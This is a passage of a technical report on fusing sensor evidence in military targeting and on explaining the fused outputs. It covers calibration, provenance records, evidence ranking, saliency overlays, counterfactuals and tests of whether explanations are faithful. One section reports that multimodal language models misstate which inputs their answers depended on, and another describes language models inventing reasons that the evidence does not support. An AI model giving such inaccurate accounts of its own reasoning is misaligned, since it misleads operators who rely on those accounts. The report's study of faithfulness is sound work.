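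The total number of training cases can also overstate the evidence behind a particular estimate. If only 10 of a model's 1,000 training images show vehicles in snow at dusk, the useful sample for assessing such a vehicle is closer to 10. *Uncertainty-aware Situational Understanding* applies this idea to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. When observations are unusual, fewer training cases are relevant, so confidence in the resulting probability should fall.

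Evidential deep learning is meant to obtain the same information from a neural network. An ordinary classifier produces one probability for each type of vehicle. An evidential network produces an amount of evidence for each type, from which the software calculates both the probabilities and a separate figure for uncertainty. If there are K types, the software adds 1 to the evidence for each type and sums the results to get S. The probability of a type is its evidence plus 1, divided by S, and the uncertainty is K divided by S.

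| Evidence for launcher | Evidence for truck | Probability of launcher | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 19 | 80% | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |

The uncertainty figure corresponds to uncommitted belief in Dempster-Shafer theory. In the middle row, the network assigns 0.7 to "launcher" and 0.1 to "truck" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. An ordinary classifier would display 80% for both of the first two rows.

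The word "evidence" is somewhat misleading here, because the network learns to produce a number rather than counting relevant training images. It can produce a high number for an image unlike anything in its training data, so developers have to test the uncertainty figure on unfamiliar images, just as they have to test the probability.

### When a network's score is a probability

A classifier's last step usually converts its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. This makes the scores look like probabilities but does not make them accurate. A network trained to recognize only launchers and trucks will still divide 100% between those two classes when given an image of a tractor.

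To find out whether the scores are calibrated, developers test the network on images that it was not trained on and whose contents they know. They group the network's answers by score and compare each group's average score with the proportion of answers that were right. If the network gave 250 images scores of about 80% and was right about 150 of them, its accuracy in that group was 60% and it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it gave another 750 images scores of about 95% and was right about 90% of them, the gap was 5 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is about 9 points and is called the expected calibration error.

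Developers can often reduce such errors by rescaling the scores, for example by dividing the raw scores by a constant before the last step. This makes the network less confident without changing which answer it ranks highest. Developers choose the constant using test images, so the correction may fail if field conditions differ from test conditions.

A change in the proportion of launchers can alone cause that failure. Suppose that half the vehicles in the test were launchers and that the network was perfectly calibrated, so that 90% of the vehicles it marked "launcher, 90%" were launchers. A score of 90% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On a road where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the prior odds are 1:9, and multiplying them by 9 gives even odds. The same score is now right half the time, although neither the network nor the quality of the images has changed. Fusion software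 should therefore use the proportion of launchers in the test to convert the score into a likelihood ratio, and then apply the prior for the road.

### Tracing shared sources

A fusion system can correct for a repeated report only if it has a record that the report is a repeat. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such records, called PROV. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing such as an image, a report or a label. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as classification or fusion. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an entity or activity. Links between the elements record, for example, that an activity used an image or that one entity was derived from another.

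For the vehicle, the record might contain these links:

| Entity | Derived from |
|---|---|
| Label "probable missile launcher" | Radar track, video classification, human report |
| Video classification | Drone image |
| Human report | Video classification |

Software can follow the links backwards from the label. It reaches the drone image twice, once through the video classification and once through the human report. This shows that the two inputs are not independent, so the software can give the report a ratio of 1 or ask an analyst how much the informant added. Written accounts of how a system reached an output can also draw on these links.

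Knowing that two opinions share a source is not enough to determine the right correction. Two analysts who study the same image may make different mistakes, so the second opinion adds some information, but if the image shows a decoy, both may be fooled. PROV records that the opinions share a source, but whoever builds the calculation has to decide how strongly they depend on each other. A PROV record also contains only what people and software enter. If the informant heard about the video classification in a telephone call that nobody logged, the informant's report will look independent of the video.

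In *High-Level Fusion*, Costa, Chang and colleagues criticise systems that only annotate items with probabilities, because the annotations lose the dependencies among the probabilities. In the vehicle example, a video classification marked 90% and a human report marked 75% would look like two separate reasons for confidence, even if one depended on the other. Costa and colleagues want a shared military picture to show how reports relate to the objects they describe, which information conflicts or is missing, and the reasoning behind its inferences.

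The record should also include how the software matched evidence to vehicles. Farrell describes an enemy track and a civilian track that cross, after which the software can no longer determine which is which. To represent this uncertainty accurately, the system would attach both possible identities to both tracks. If later evidence shows that one track is civilian, the system can infer that the other is the enemy. An operator who did not know about the crossing might rely on an identification made before it, and Farrell warns that the resulting mistake could be catastrophic.

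### Messages without explanations

The same problem arises when people or systems pass on conclusions without including the basis for them. Hammond and his co-author Anthony Isenor modelled this meta-uncertainty, using Bayesian networks to represent the reasoning in their two scenarios.

The vehicle example illustrates their remedy of assigning probabilities to the possible interpretations. A unit receives the message "launcher, 80%" from a neighbour and also has the informant's report, with its ratio of 3. The correct probability is 92% if the neighbour's figure does not already include that report, and 80% if it does. A unit that considers the two interpretations equally probable, given everything known, should use the average, about 86%.

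With the losses used earlier, "hostile" becomes the recommended label only when its probability is above 91%. A recipient who assumed that the message excluded the report would therefore apply the label, while one who allowed for both interpretations would not. If the neighbour had added "includes the informant's report", the recipient would have known which interpretation was correct. Without those words, the recipient can assign a probability to each interpretation, but this requires thinking of the correct one. The study's models show that an omission can do harm, but not how often this happens in real communications.

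### Which qualities researchers measure

The survey by Gutiérrez and colleagues is the broadest on how researchers use fusion to improve information quality. Its main review covers 71 papers published up to December 2020. It sorts qualities into four categories: intrinsic (such as accuracy), contextual (such as timeliness), representational (such as consistency), and accessibility. Intrinsic qualities appeared in 62 papers and contextual ones in only 19.

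Some papers named freshness (how recent the information is) as a quality of interest, but none measured freshness or redundancy. For the vehicle, an operator especially needs to know whether a day-old report still applies and whether it repeats other information. Of the 71 papers, 50 tested their proposals in some way, and 39 of those checked whether the quality of the information had improved.

Only one paper measured reliability, using a method that rated a sensor as more reliable the closer its readings were to the group average. This is reasonable when sensors fail at random, but if a decoy causes three of four sensors to give wrong readings, the method will give the lowest rating to the sensor that was right.

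The survey is also limited for this report's purposes because Gutiérrez and colleagues excluded work on the quality of the information that enters a fusion system, which they consider a separate problem that deserves its own review. That exclusion covers much of the meta-information that commanders want, such as an informant's record.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong assumptions

The calculations so far depend on someone deciding how common launchers are, how often each source is wrong, which sources are independent and which possibilities belong on the list. Bodenmüller's software can switch to a different table when an enemy is jamming a radar, but the jamming has to be detected first.

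Deception is the hardest case because the enemy deliberately changes those figures. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, which was designed to prevent collisions. Bodenmüller warns that anyone can easily falsify the messages. If 95% of neutral ships and 5% of enemy ships broadcast a neutral identity, the likelihood ratio is 19, and receiving such a broadcast raises the probability that a ship is neutral from 50% to 95%. If half of the enemy's ships start broadcasting a neutral identity, the messages look the same, but the ratio falls to 1.9 and the correct probability to 66%.

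Decoys can defeat several sensors at once. Suppose that of every 100 vehicles on the road, 10 are launchers, 10 are trucks carrying dummy launchers and 80 are other vehicles. The dummies move at the same speed as launchers, and the video model cannot distinguish them. Based on the radar and video evidence, the probability is then 45% for a launcher, 45% for a dummy and 10% for anything else. Software whose list of vehicle types omits dummies will still report 80% for "launcher".

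To tell a launcher from a dummy, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a heat signature that the dummy lacks, and a reason to look for it. Displaying conflicts between sources would not help, because the radar and the video model agree. Farrell's "none of the above" would not help either, because it grows only when sources contradict one another. A third sensor that the dummy also fools would raise the combined probability of "launcher or dummy" but leave the two equally likely.

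## How explanations of fused outputs are generated

An explanation can use only what the fusion system makes available: the belief contributed by each source, the internal values of a neural network, a log of processing steps, or sometimes just the final label. Explanation methods differ mainly in which of these they use.

### Ranking the evidence

An operator who reads "probable missile launcher" may first want to know which source mattered most. In the 1990s Todd Mansell, an Australian defence researcher, built a prototype named Horizon to show this to a submarine's sonar team, which classifies other vessels from sonar, radar emissions, periscope sightings and intelligence reports. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes the method. The paper dates from about 1997, although its online copy has a later date.

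Horizon's input is one belief function per source, which may leave some belief uncommitted. After combining them, it scores the information in each:

I(bel) = −Σ log q(a)

The sum runs over every set *a* of possible answers. The term q(a), the commonality of *a*, is the total belief that the source assigned to *a* or any set containing it.

Suppose the vehicle can only be a launcher or a truck, and the video model assigns 0.8 to "launcher" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The commonality is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for "launcher", 0.2 for "truck" and 0.2 for the set of both. With natural logarithms, the score is −(ln 1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.2) = 3.22. A source that leaves everything uncommitted scores 0. The scores of independent sources add up to the score of the combined evidence before normalisation, so each score is that source's share of the total.

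The table adds a radar that weakly supports "launcher" and a second drone that saw a truck. In each row, the last two columns give the belief in "launcher" with all three sources minus the belief without that row's source.

| Source | Belief | Information | Effect on "launcher", conflict kept | Effect on "launcher", after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.4 launcher | 1.02 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
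| Video model | 0.8 launcher | 3.22 | +0.14 | +0.52 |
| Second drone | 0.7 truck | 2.41 | −0.62 | −0.19 |

Horizon would rank the video model as the most influential source and the radar as the least. But the information score has no sign, so it does not show whether a source supports the label or counts against it. The second drone counts against the label but ranks above the radar, and an operator who saw only the ranking could think the drone supports the label.

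Horizon takes its measure from Hong Xu and Philippe Smets. Their 1995 conference paper, *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*, also compares the conclusion with and without a source. Unlike Horizon's measure, this comparison has a sign. It simplifies the approach in Strat and Lowrance's *Explaining Evidential Analyses* (1989), which reduces each source's credibility slightly and measures how much the conclusion changes. Xu and Smets prove that removing the source gives the same answer if the software keeps the conflict.

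The two measures can rank different sources first. With conflict kept, the second drone has by far the largest effect on "launcher", because it turns most of that belief into conflict. In an example from Xu and Smets, a captain estimates how many days late a ship will arrive. The evidence about maintenance carries the most information (102.95, against 67.60 for the weather forecast and 60.47 for loading), yet it raises the belief in a delay of at most one day by only 0.08, while the forecast raises it by 0.27. A display that names "the most influential source" should therefore state what that source influenced.

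In Horizon's main window, a red line connects the most influential source to the conclusion, and a text window names the most and least influential sources. In Mansell's example, the most influential source is an eyewitness report. An operator who doubts the eyewitness can discount or remove the report and recalculate.

Horizon can also automatically discount a source by 0% if someone has rated it "certain", 20% if "probable" and 40% if "possible". If the video model were rated "probable" and the other sources "certain", its score would fall from 3.22 to 2.04 and the second drone would rank first. The explanation should include the ratings, because a person's choice of rating can change the ranking.

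The scores add up correctly only if the sources are independent. If an informant repeated the video model's label, Horizon would score the report as independent information. Mansell relies on the operator to notice such repetition, but admits that this is often difficult with intelligence reports. He tested the prototype only on a limited set of synthetic data.

A Bayesian system can produce a similar ranking from the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, known as the weight of evidence. For the vehicle's original figures, the radar contributes +1.39, the video +2.20, and the prior −2.20. The total is 1.39, or odds of 4:1. The prior, which reflects the assumption that launchers are rare, cancels the video's contribution, but a ranking that lists only sensors omits the prior.

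### Highlighting what a classifier used

If the video model has the most influence on the fused output, the operator may want to know which parts of the video affected that model's output. Feature attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to a trained model's output. For images, these scores are usually shown as a coloured overlay.

The software can produce the overlay by covering parts of the image in turn. If the score for "launcher" drops from 90% to 40% when the software covers the long tube on the vehicle's back, but only to 88% when it covers the cab, the software highlights the tube. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the network from the score to the pixels. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed.

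*An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) applies a technique based on relevance propagation to video with sound. The platform, the Situational Understanding Explorer (SUE), displays events detected by different coalition partners' sensors. In a clip of a shooting, it highlights the gunman in red but not a man walking past. It also identifies the key moments and shows that the pictures mattered more than the sound. Such a technique separates movement from appearance, so it could show whether a model had responded to the shape of a launcher's tube or to the tube being raised.

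Highlighting has two limitations for fused outputs. When each source has its own classifier, the overlay explains only one of them, and it would look the same even if the radar contradicted the video. The overlay also shows which area influenced the model, but not what in that area did. If a tube is highlighted, the model may have responded to its shape, colour or shadow.

### Similar past cases

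A system can also explain a classification by showing examples it treats as similar. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) lists training data, and how closely the new input matches it, among the things a machine might use to answer "why?"

To find similar cases, the software typically compares the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final step with the lists for the training images. It shows the closest matches with their true labels. For the vehicle, it might show two launchers and a fuel truck with a long tank, which would draw the operator's attention to the difference between a tank and a launch tube. If the vehicle is driving through snow and all three examples are from summer, the operator also has a reason to doubt the model's confidence.

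A search for similar training images always returns a result. Even an image of a tractor has a closest match among the images of launchers, so the display needs to include how close the match is. The network may also rate two images as similar because they share a camera angle or a stretch of road. Coalitions face a further obstacle, since an ally may be willing to share a classifier but not the images used to train it.

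### What would have changed the label

The software produces a counterfactual explanation by altering or removing one input and repeating the calculation to check whether the output changes. The table shows the results for the vehicle when the inputs include an independent human report, assuming that the software uses the label "probable launcher" above 60%.

| Change | Probability of launcher | Label |
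|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | Probable launcher |
| No human report | 80% | Probable launcher |
| No radar | 75% | Probable launcher |
| No video | 57% | Unidentified vehicle |
| Video model answers "not a launcher" | 13% | Unidentified vehicle |
| Launchers are one vehicle in a hundred | 52% | Unidentified vehicle |

The software could condense this into "without the video, the label would change". An operator who knows the camera has been unreliable that morning can act on it immediately. The last row shows that the label also depends on the prior, but the operator will learn this only if the designers make the software vary its assumptions as well as its inputs.

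Removing a source has a different effect from reversing its output. Without the video, the probability of "launcher" is 57%, but it would be 13% if the video model had rejected that label. An explanation that describes the label only as "dependent on the video" could mean either.

Counterfactuals also give wrong results when sources repeat one another. If the informant was repeating the video model's label, removing the video should also remove the report, leaving only the radar and a probability of 31%. Software that removes only the video will show 57% instead. The number of possible changes also grows quickly with the number of sources. There are 7 ways to remove one or more of three sources but more than a million with 20, so designers usually look for the smallest change that alters the label.

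### Narratives from provenance records

None of these methods describes the order of events. This gap matters most when an operator looks back at the screen and finds that something has changed. Steven Wark and Marcin Nowina-Krowicki of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, with two US Navy colleagues, describe a remedy in the OZCHI workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018). Their remedy is part of Allied IMPACT (AIM), an international prototype in which one operator supervises more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. In such a system, a single updated intelligence report can change the fused picture, the limits on where vehicles may go and the tasks available to them.

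A component stores the messages that pass through AIM's central hub as a provenance record in the PROV format. To explain an item, such as a suggestion to reassess a drone's task, the software follows the record's links back through everything that influenced it. It can also follow the links forwards from a changed report to find its consequences.

The software then arranges what it has found into a story, using Rhetorical Structure Theory, a linguistic account of how the parts of a text relate to one another. A central statement, the nucleus, has supporting statements, or satellites, which may have satellites of their own. AIM uses five kinds of satellite: preparation, background, elaboration, continuation and conclusion. The statements form a tree, and the software shortens the story by cutting branches. It uses a model of the operator's needs, workload and previous use of the system to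 decide which branches to cut.

AIM first notifies the operator that a narrative is available. If the operator opens it, a virtual human describes the events while a table shows their order and a map highlights the places and vehicles involved. For the missile launcher, the nucleus might be "Vehicle 7 is now a probable missile launcher". One satellite could give the background that the radar had tracked it as an unidentified vehicle since 13:40, and another that the video model had classified it as a launcher at 13:58. If the drone's route passes within range, the conclusion would be that the operator should reconsider the route.

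Like the record behind it, such a narrative can expose a repeated report, but it shows less about how much each source mattered. A provenance link records that the software used an input but not how much the input changed the result, so a report with a likelihood ratio of 1 would appear in the story alongside the video that determined the label. A fluent narrative could make that report seem more important than it was. Adding each source's weight to the record would fix this. Wark and colleagues describe a working system but no trial with operators.

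### Layers of detail

AIM adjusts the length of its story by estimating what the operator needs. Designers can instead let users choose. Preece and Cerutti propose an "explanation object" that holds material for everyone with an interest in a system, from the people who built it to operators, decision-makers and auditors. Each takes out the part they need. The object has three layers:

| Layer | What it is meant to show | For the vehicle |
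|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The system "did the thing right" | The highlighted tube in the drone image and the speed that the radar measured |
| Justification | The system "did the right thing" | Why a long tube and a slow, steady speed together suggest a launcher |
| Assurance | The system "does the right thing" | The alternatives it considered, such as a fuel truck, and the policy that it applied |

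The traceability layer comes from the model's internal states. The software builds the other two layers afterwards but links each to the one beneath it, so that the justification is not simply invented.

Their example is a public marketplace where cameras detect apparently violent movement. The system retrieves sound recordings from the same place and finds rhythmic chanting. Together, the movement and chanting indicate a harmless local dance. The traceability layer would highlight the movements and sounds, the justification layer would explain why together they suggest a dance, and the assurance layer would show that the system had considered both a harmless and an aggressive interpretation. Preece and Cerutti acknowledge that the machine might not be able to identify the dance, in which case it would pass the evidence to a person who could.

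SUE puts some of this into practice. Its map colours each event according to the system's confidence that something significant is happening, and the user can open the event or ask for more information in a chat panel. For events that combine several detections, neural networks find the simple events, logical rules connect them, and the user can see which rules applied. In the air-defence example, a rule might be "a launcher and a fire-control radar within two kilometres form a battery". An operator who saw this rule would realise that the system had inferred the battery. This is one of the few methods that show how the system combined its evidence, but it works only for the part of the system that uses explicit rules. Barrett-Powell and colleagues had integrated the technology and planned to test layered explanations on people later.

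*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) divides the layers by the question each answers: what the system did, why, and what would have happened otherwise. It also raises the question of whether explanations should always be visible or appear only when needed. In the same workshop collection as the AIM paper, Mor Vered and colleagues found that letting people choose what to see reduced their workload without lowering their performance, compared with showing everything in a fixed order.

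### Explainability and tellability

An explanation is more useful if the operator can act on what it reveals. Preece and colleagues use "explainability" for information passing from the machine to the person and "tellability" for information passing the other way. Tellability matters because a unit in the field rarely has the time or the data to retrain a neural network.

Braines and colleagues describe a case in which a user connects a camera outside a nightclub to a general activity classifier trained on a public collection of everyday activities and sports. The classifier repeatedly reports "shotput" and "hammer throw". Highlighting can help the user understand what in the scene causes these answers. The user marks both classes as regular for that camera, and later stages of processing ignore them.

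In the other example, a user defines a new event, the explosion of an improvised bomb, from sounds the system can already detect, such as an explosion and a siren. The user sets which sound starts the event, which one ends it, and how close together they must be in time and space. The software turns the definition into logical rules, which the user can share with coalition partners.

In the vehicle example, the operator asks why the video model chose "launcher" and sees a highlighted cylinder. The operator knows that water tankers with similar cylinders are common in the district and enters this into the software. If the software then assumes that the model mislabels 30% of other vehicles as launchers instead of 10%, the video's likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3. When the video is combined with the radar, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher falls from 80% to 57%.

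Local knowledge can also introduce mistakes. If the classifier mistook a real assault outside the nightclub for a hammer throw, the user's instruction would hide it. A mistaken rule shared across a coalition would hide similar events elsewhere, so the provenance record should include what people told the system as well as the sensor data.

### Text written by language models

Armed forces have begun to use large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to summarise intelligence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American deployments, including Anthropic's Claude, which has been available on a classified cloud for this purpose since November 2024. Such models can turn almost any record into readable sentences, but the value of an explanation depends on the information the model was given.

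The most constrained explanations fill a fixed template with values from a log, for example: "Radar: slow, steady speed, ratio 4. Video, 13:58: launcher, ratio 9. Prior: 1 in 10. Result: 80%." Readers can check each value against the log, and the text is wrong only if the log is wrong or incomplete. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses a much simpler template. Breaking Defense reported that in June 2025 its director, Frank Whitworth, announced that the agency was marking intelligence products made without human involvement as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to ExecutiveGov, he considered it necessary for the president and combat commanders to understand the label. The label indicates how the agency made the product, but not its sources or how certain it is.

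Some systems mix logged facts with a language model's commentary. *LogSemFuse* (2026), a civilian design for detecting anomalies in computer logs, traces which signals contributed to its decision, lists the patterns and rules that matched, and adds a language model's rationale to the same explanation. Readers can check the patterns and rules against the log, but may not notice where the rationale begins.

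A model can also write an answer that cites documents. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes such a system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, designed to run without an internet connection. The software converts diagrams in manuals into text, splits the manuals into overlapping passages, and stores each passage with its title and page number. When an analyst asks a question, the software retrieves the 20 passages closest in meaning, compares each with the question more carefully, and gives at most five to the language model. The model is instructed to use only those passages and to cite them.

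In a pilot study, the system and four analysts took the same ten-question test on radar and antenna doctrine. Three analysts answered everything correctly and the fourth got eight right. They took 26.5 minutes on average. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes, but it gave only the letters of its answers. When the researchers required a justification of two to four lines, the same model again scored eight but took 20.3 minutes. A smaller model scored seven without justifications and five with them. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the written reasoning can lead a small model to the wrong answer. However, the tests with and without justifications also differed in how much randomness the model used, and a difference of two questions may be chance. No analyst used the system in the study, so it did not test whether written justifications help.

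The Brazilian system cites doctrine rather than sensor reports. For the vehicle, it could retrieve the page describing a launcher's tube, which would help an analyst check the drone image. A similar system could retrieve the informant's report. In either case, the citation would prove that the document exists and that the software found it, but not that it contributed to the 80%. The retrieval software might find a relevant report that the fusion system never received. To explain the label, the retrieval software would have to search only the inputs listed in the provenance record.

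The least constrained text is a model's free account of why it, or another system, reached a conclusion. Asked why the vehicle is a launcher, a model might write that "its raised tube and position near the bridge suggest that it is preparing to fire", although no sensor had detected a raised tube. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), a study of explanations based on personal sensing data such as sleep and movement, defines "epistemic overreach" as implying more than the evidence can justify. It compares open explanations with bounded ones, for which the model is told to stay within the evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from inference and express appropriate uncertainty. A bounded account of the vehicle would add that no source had reported a raised tube. It might still give the wrong reason for the label, because a model can keep to the evidence without any information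 about how the fusion software weighed it.

The problem is greater if the language model does the fusion itself. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models attract armed forces partly because they could weigh conflicting evidence, whereas earlier agents would probably display only the most confident sensor's output. Bodenmüller's software, however, already combines likelihoods from every source without a language model. An agent built on a language model has no table of likelihood ratios to log. A record could show which reports the agent received, but only the agent's own account would describe how it weighed them.

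*D-SECURE* (2026), a civilian system for detecting misinformation, lets users question the language model that combines its evidence. Experts see all the original evidence, while other users get a simplified answer without it, to avoid overloading them with technical terms. This leaves non-experts, who are least able to judge the model's answer, without the original evidence to check it against.

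Language models can also leave people less time to read explanations. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that adding them to Maven, an American military AI platform, raised the number of targets it could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. In it, the journalist Katrina Manson warns that such speed is eroding people's ability to check the results. She also describes an artillery targeter who repeatedly clicked "accept" on suggested targets with little information about why the machine had flagged them. The account doesn't say when this happened, so it may have been before Maven used language models.

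### What each method reveals

The reading times here are rough estimates based on the amount of material an operator would have to take in.

| Method | Sources | Fusion rule | Missing evidence | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ranking | Influence of each | Partly, if it includes the prior and discounts | No | A glance |
| Highlighting | Detail within one source, or the balance between pictures and sound | No | No | A few seconds |
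| Similar cases | How one input compares with training data | No | Gaps in the training data | 10 to 30 seconds |
| Counterfactual | Which ones the label depends on | Partly, through thresholds and priors | Only if designers include possible new evidence | A few seconds |
| Provenance narrative | All recorded inputs, their order and any repetition | The steps but not the weights | Only if the record lists expected inputs | 30 seconds or more |
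| Layered explanation | As much as the user asks for | Yes, where the system uses explicit rules | Possibly, among the alternatives considered | A glance to several minutes |
| Text from logged facts | Whatever the log contains | Whatever the log contains | Only if the log lists expected inputs | A few seconds |
| Text with citations | Documents found, which the fusion system may not have used | No | May turn up an unused report | A minute or more to check |
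| Free account | May omit or invent them | May be wrong | May mention it, but unreliably | Seconds to read, much longer to check |

An operator with time for only a glance and one question would learn the most from a ranking of the evidence for and against the label, plus a single counterfactual, for example "Mainly video; without it, unidentified." An analyst who has to defend the label to others would gain more from the provenance record and the original image.

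The explanations are weakest on missing evidence. Software can report that the drone's hourly update has not arrived only if it has a record that one was due. If the enemy is using dummy launchers that are not in the software's list of vehicle types, the ranking, the highlighted tube and the narrative may all accurately explain how the software reached the wrong probability. Tellability remedies this by letting an operator who knows about the dummies add them to the list.

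## Whether generated explanations match what the system did

Suppose a neural network fuses the radar, the drone video and the human report into "probable missile launcher, 80%", and a language model adds the sentence "The radar track shows the slow, steady movement typical of a launcher." The radar did record that movement, and launchers do move that way. But when an engineer deletes the radar data and runs the network again, the output is still 80%. The sentence is plausible, meaning that a reader would find it convincing, but not faithful, because the network's answer did not depend on the radar data.

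An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the network had learned to recognise launchers by the gravel they were parked on in the training images, a faithful overlay would highlight gravel. The operator would find this odd and be right to doubt the label. Researchers therefore can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation looks right. They have to change something in the system and see what happens to the output or the explanation.

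### Removing the evidence

The engineer in the example ran a deletion test. For images, the software removes the pixels that an overlay ranks highest and records how far the score falls. If covering the top-ranked tenth of the image lowers the score for "launcher" from 90% to 35%, while covering a random tenth lowers it only to 85%, the overlay has marked pixels that the network relies on. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blurred image and restoring the top-ranked parts first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a faithful ranking should make the score rise quickly.

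When pixels are covered with a grey patch, the network may respond to the patch itself. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) warn in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that this can bias the test. They used artificial data whose labels followed logical rules, so they knew exactly what information a correct classification needed. Every highlighting method they analysed missed some of that information in some scenarios.

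Redundant evidence can also mislead. If either the radar or the video alone is enough to produce the label "launcher", deleting the radar will not change the label, even if the network used both. So the engineer also has to run the network on each source by itself.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models that accept text and images, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model what it would answer if it had only one of the two inputs, then ran it with only that input. One task was to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Another was to answer questions about a road scene filmed by six cameras on a car, with the cameras split into two sets of three. The table shows how often each input was enough to reproduce the model's full answer.

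| Enough to reproduce the answer | Films: model's account | Films: test | Cameras: model's account | Cameras: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary, or only camera set A | 48.8% | 25.5% | 30.4% | 21.6% |
| Only the poster, or only camera set B | 8.3% | 16.9% | 27.2% | 14.3% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% | 41.3% | 59.3% |
| Neither one alone | 14.3% | 38.0% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

For films, the models' explanations overstated how much the answers relied on the plot summary and seldom indicated that an answer depended on both inputs. For cameras, the explanations understated how often either set was enough on its own.

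The researchers also gave each model only one of the two inputs and asked what it would answer if it also had the other. In the median case, restoring the missing cameras changed 28.7% of answers, but the models had predicted a change for only 1.8%. For films, the figures were 70.1% and 9.6%. The 70.1% is high partly because the researchers counted a list of genres as changed if a single genre differed, but under a looser rule it was still 62.9%.

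This is the result most relevant to fusion, where a sensor often drops out. A model's warning that its remaining evidence is insufficient deserves attention, because in the median case on the camera task, every such warning concerned an answer that changed. But the models gave a warning for only about 59% of the answers that changed, so the absence of a warning is weak reassurance.

One result supports the models' accounts. Each camera question was labelled with the camera that showed the evidence. When a model attributed its answer to a single set of cameras, that set was the one with the evidence 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the sets the researchers inferred from the tests. But a model can identify where the evidence is without basing its answer on it, and the task had only 55 questions.

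### Randomising the network

A deletion test shows whether the highlighted area matters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked the more basic question of whether an overlay depends at all on what the network has learned.

They took trained image classifiers, including one trained on a large collection of photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so an overlay that explained what the network had learned should change completely. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and classifies new ones no better than chance.

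Two methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed. The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their overlays stayed the same however much of the network was random. These overlays also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such a method would produce a convincing outline of a launcher even if the network could not recognise one.

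With other methods, the explanations changed in ways that an analyst comparing the pictures by eye would have missed. The gradient multiplied by the input still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the correlation between the old and new scores, taking into account whether each pixel supported or opposed the label, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This matters for the coalition platform SUE because its overlays use a technique based on relevance propagation, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one form of relevance propagation is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the input in some networks.

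A method can pass the test without being faithful, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports a later finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the results depend on the data used, so researchers should not rely on this test alone to compare methods.

### Radar images of military vehicles

The best-studied military example is MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten vehicles, including the T-72 tank. Two US defence research agencies released the collection in the late 1990s. Neural networks identify the vehicles with about 99% accuracy.

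Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of each image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground differed between vehicle types in ways the network could learn. A network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%, so we cannot tell from 99% accuracy on full images which part a network is using.

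Earlier work that Shaya cites shows that networks do use the ground. When Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the images given to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they removed the vehicle instead, accuracy fell to 27%.

Relying on the background hurts performance when the scene changes. Using a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya trained a network on simple scenes and tested it on cluttered ones. It scored 22.8% on full images and 30.8% when trained and tested on the vehicle alone. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem, and the resulting network extracted even more information from the background than one pretrained on photographs.

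An overlay that highlighted only the tank would therefore look right on MSTAR but could well be unfaithful. Researchers who produce overlays for these images have not always tested whether they are faithful. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) shows sample overlays and discusses them. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) goes further, reporting numerical measures of fidelity and sensitivity as well as ratings of how valid the overlays appear. *PAHD* (2024), which has a US Army co-author, presents an explainable classifier intended to inform commanding officers and reports 99.2% accuracy on MSTAR. Given Shaya's results, that figure is weak evidence that the classifier recognises vehicles and no evidence that its explanations are faithful.

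### Planting a cue

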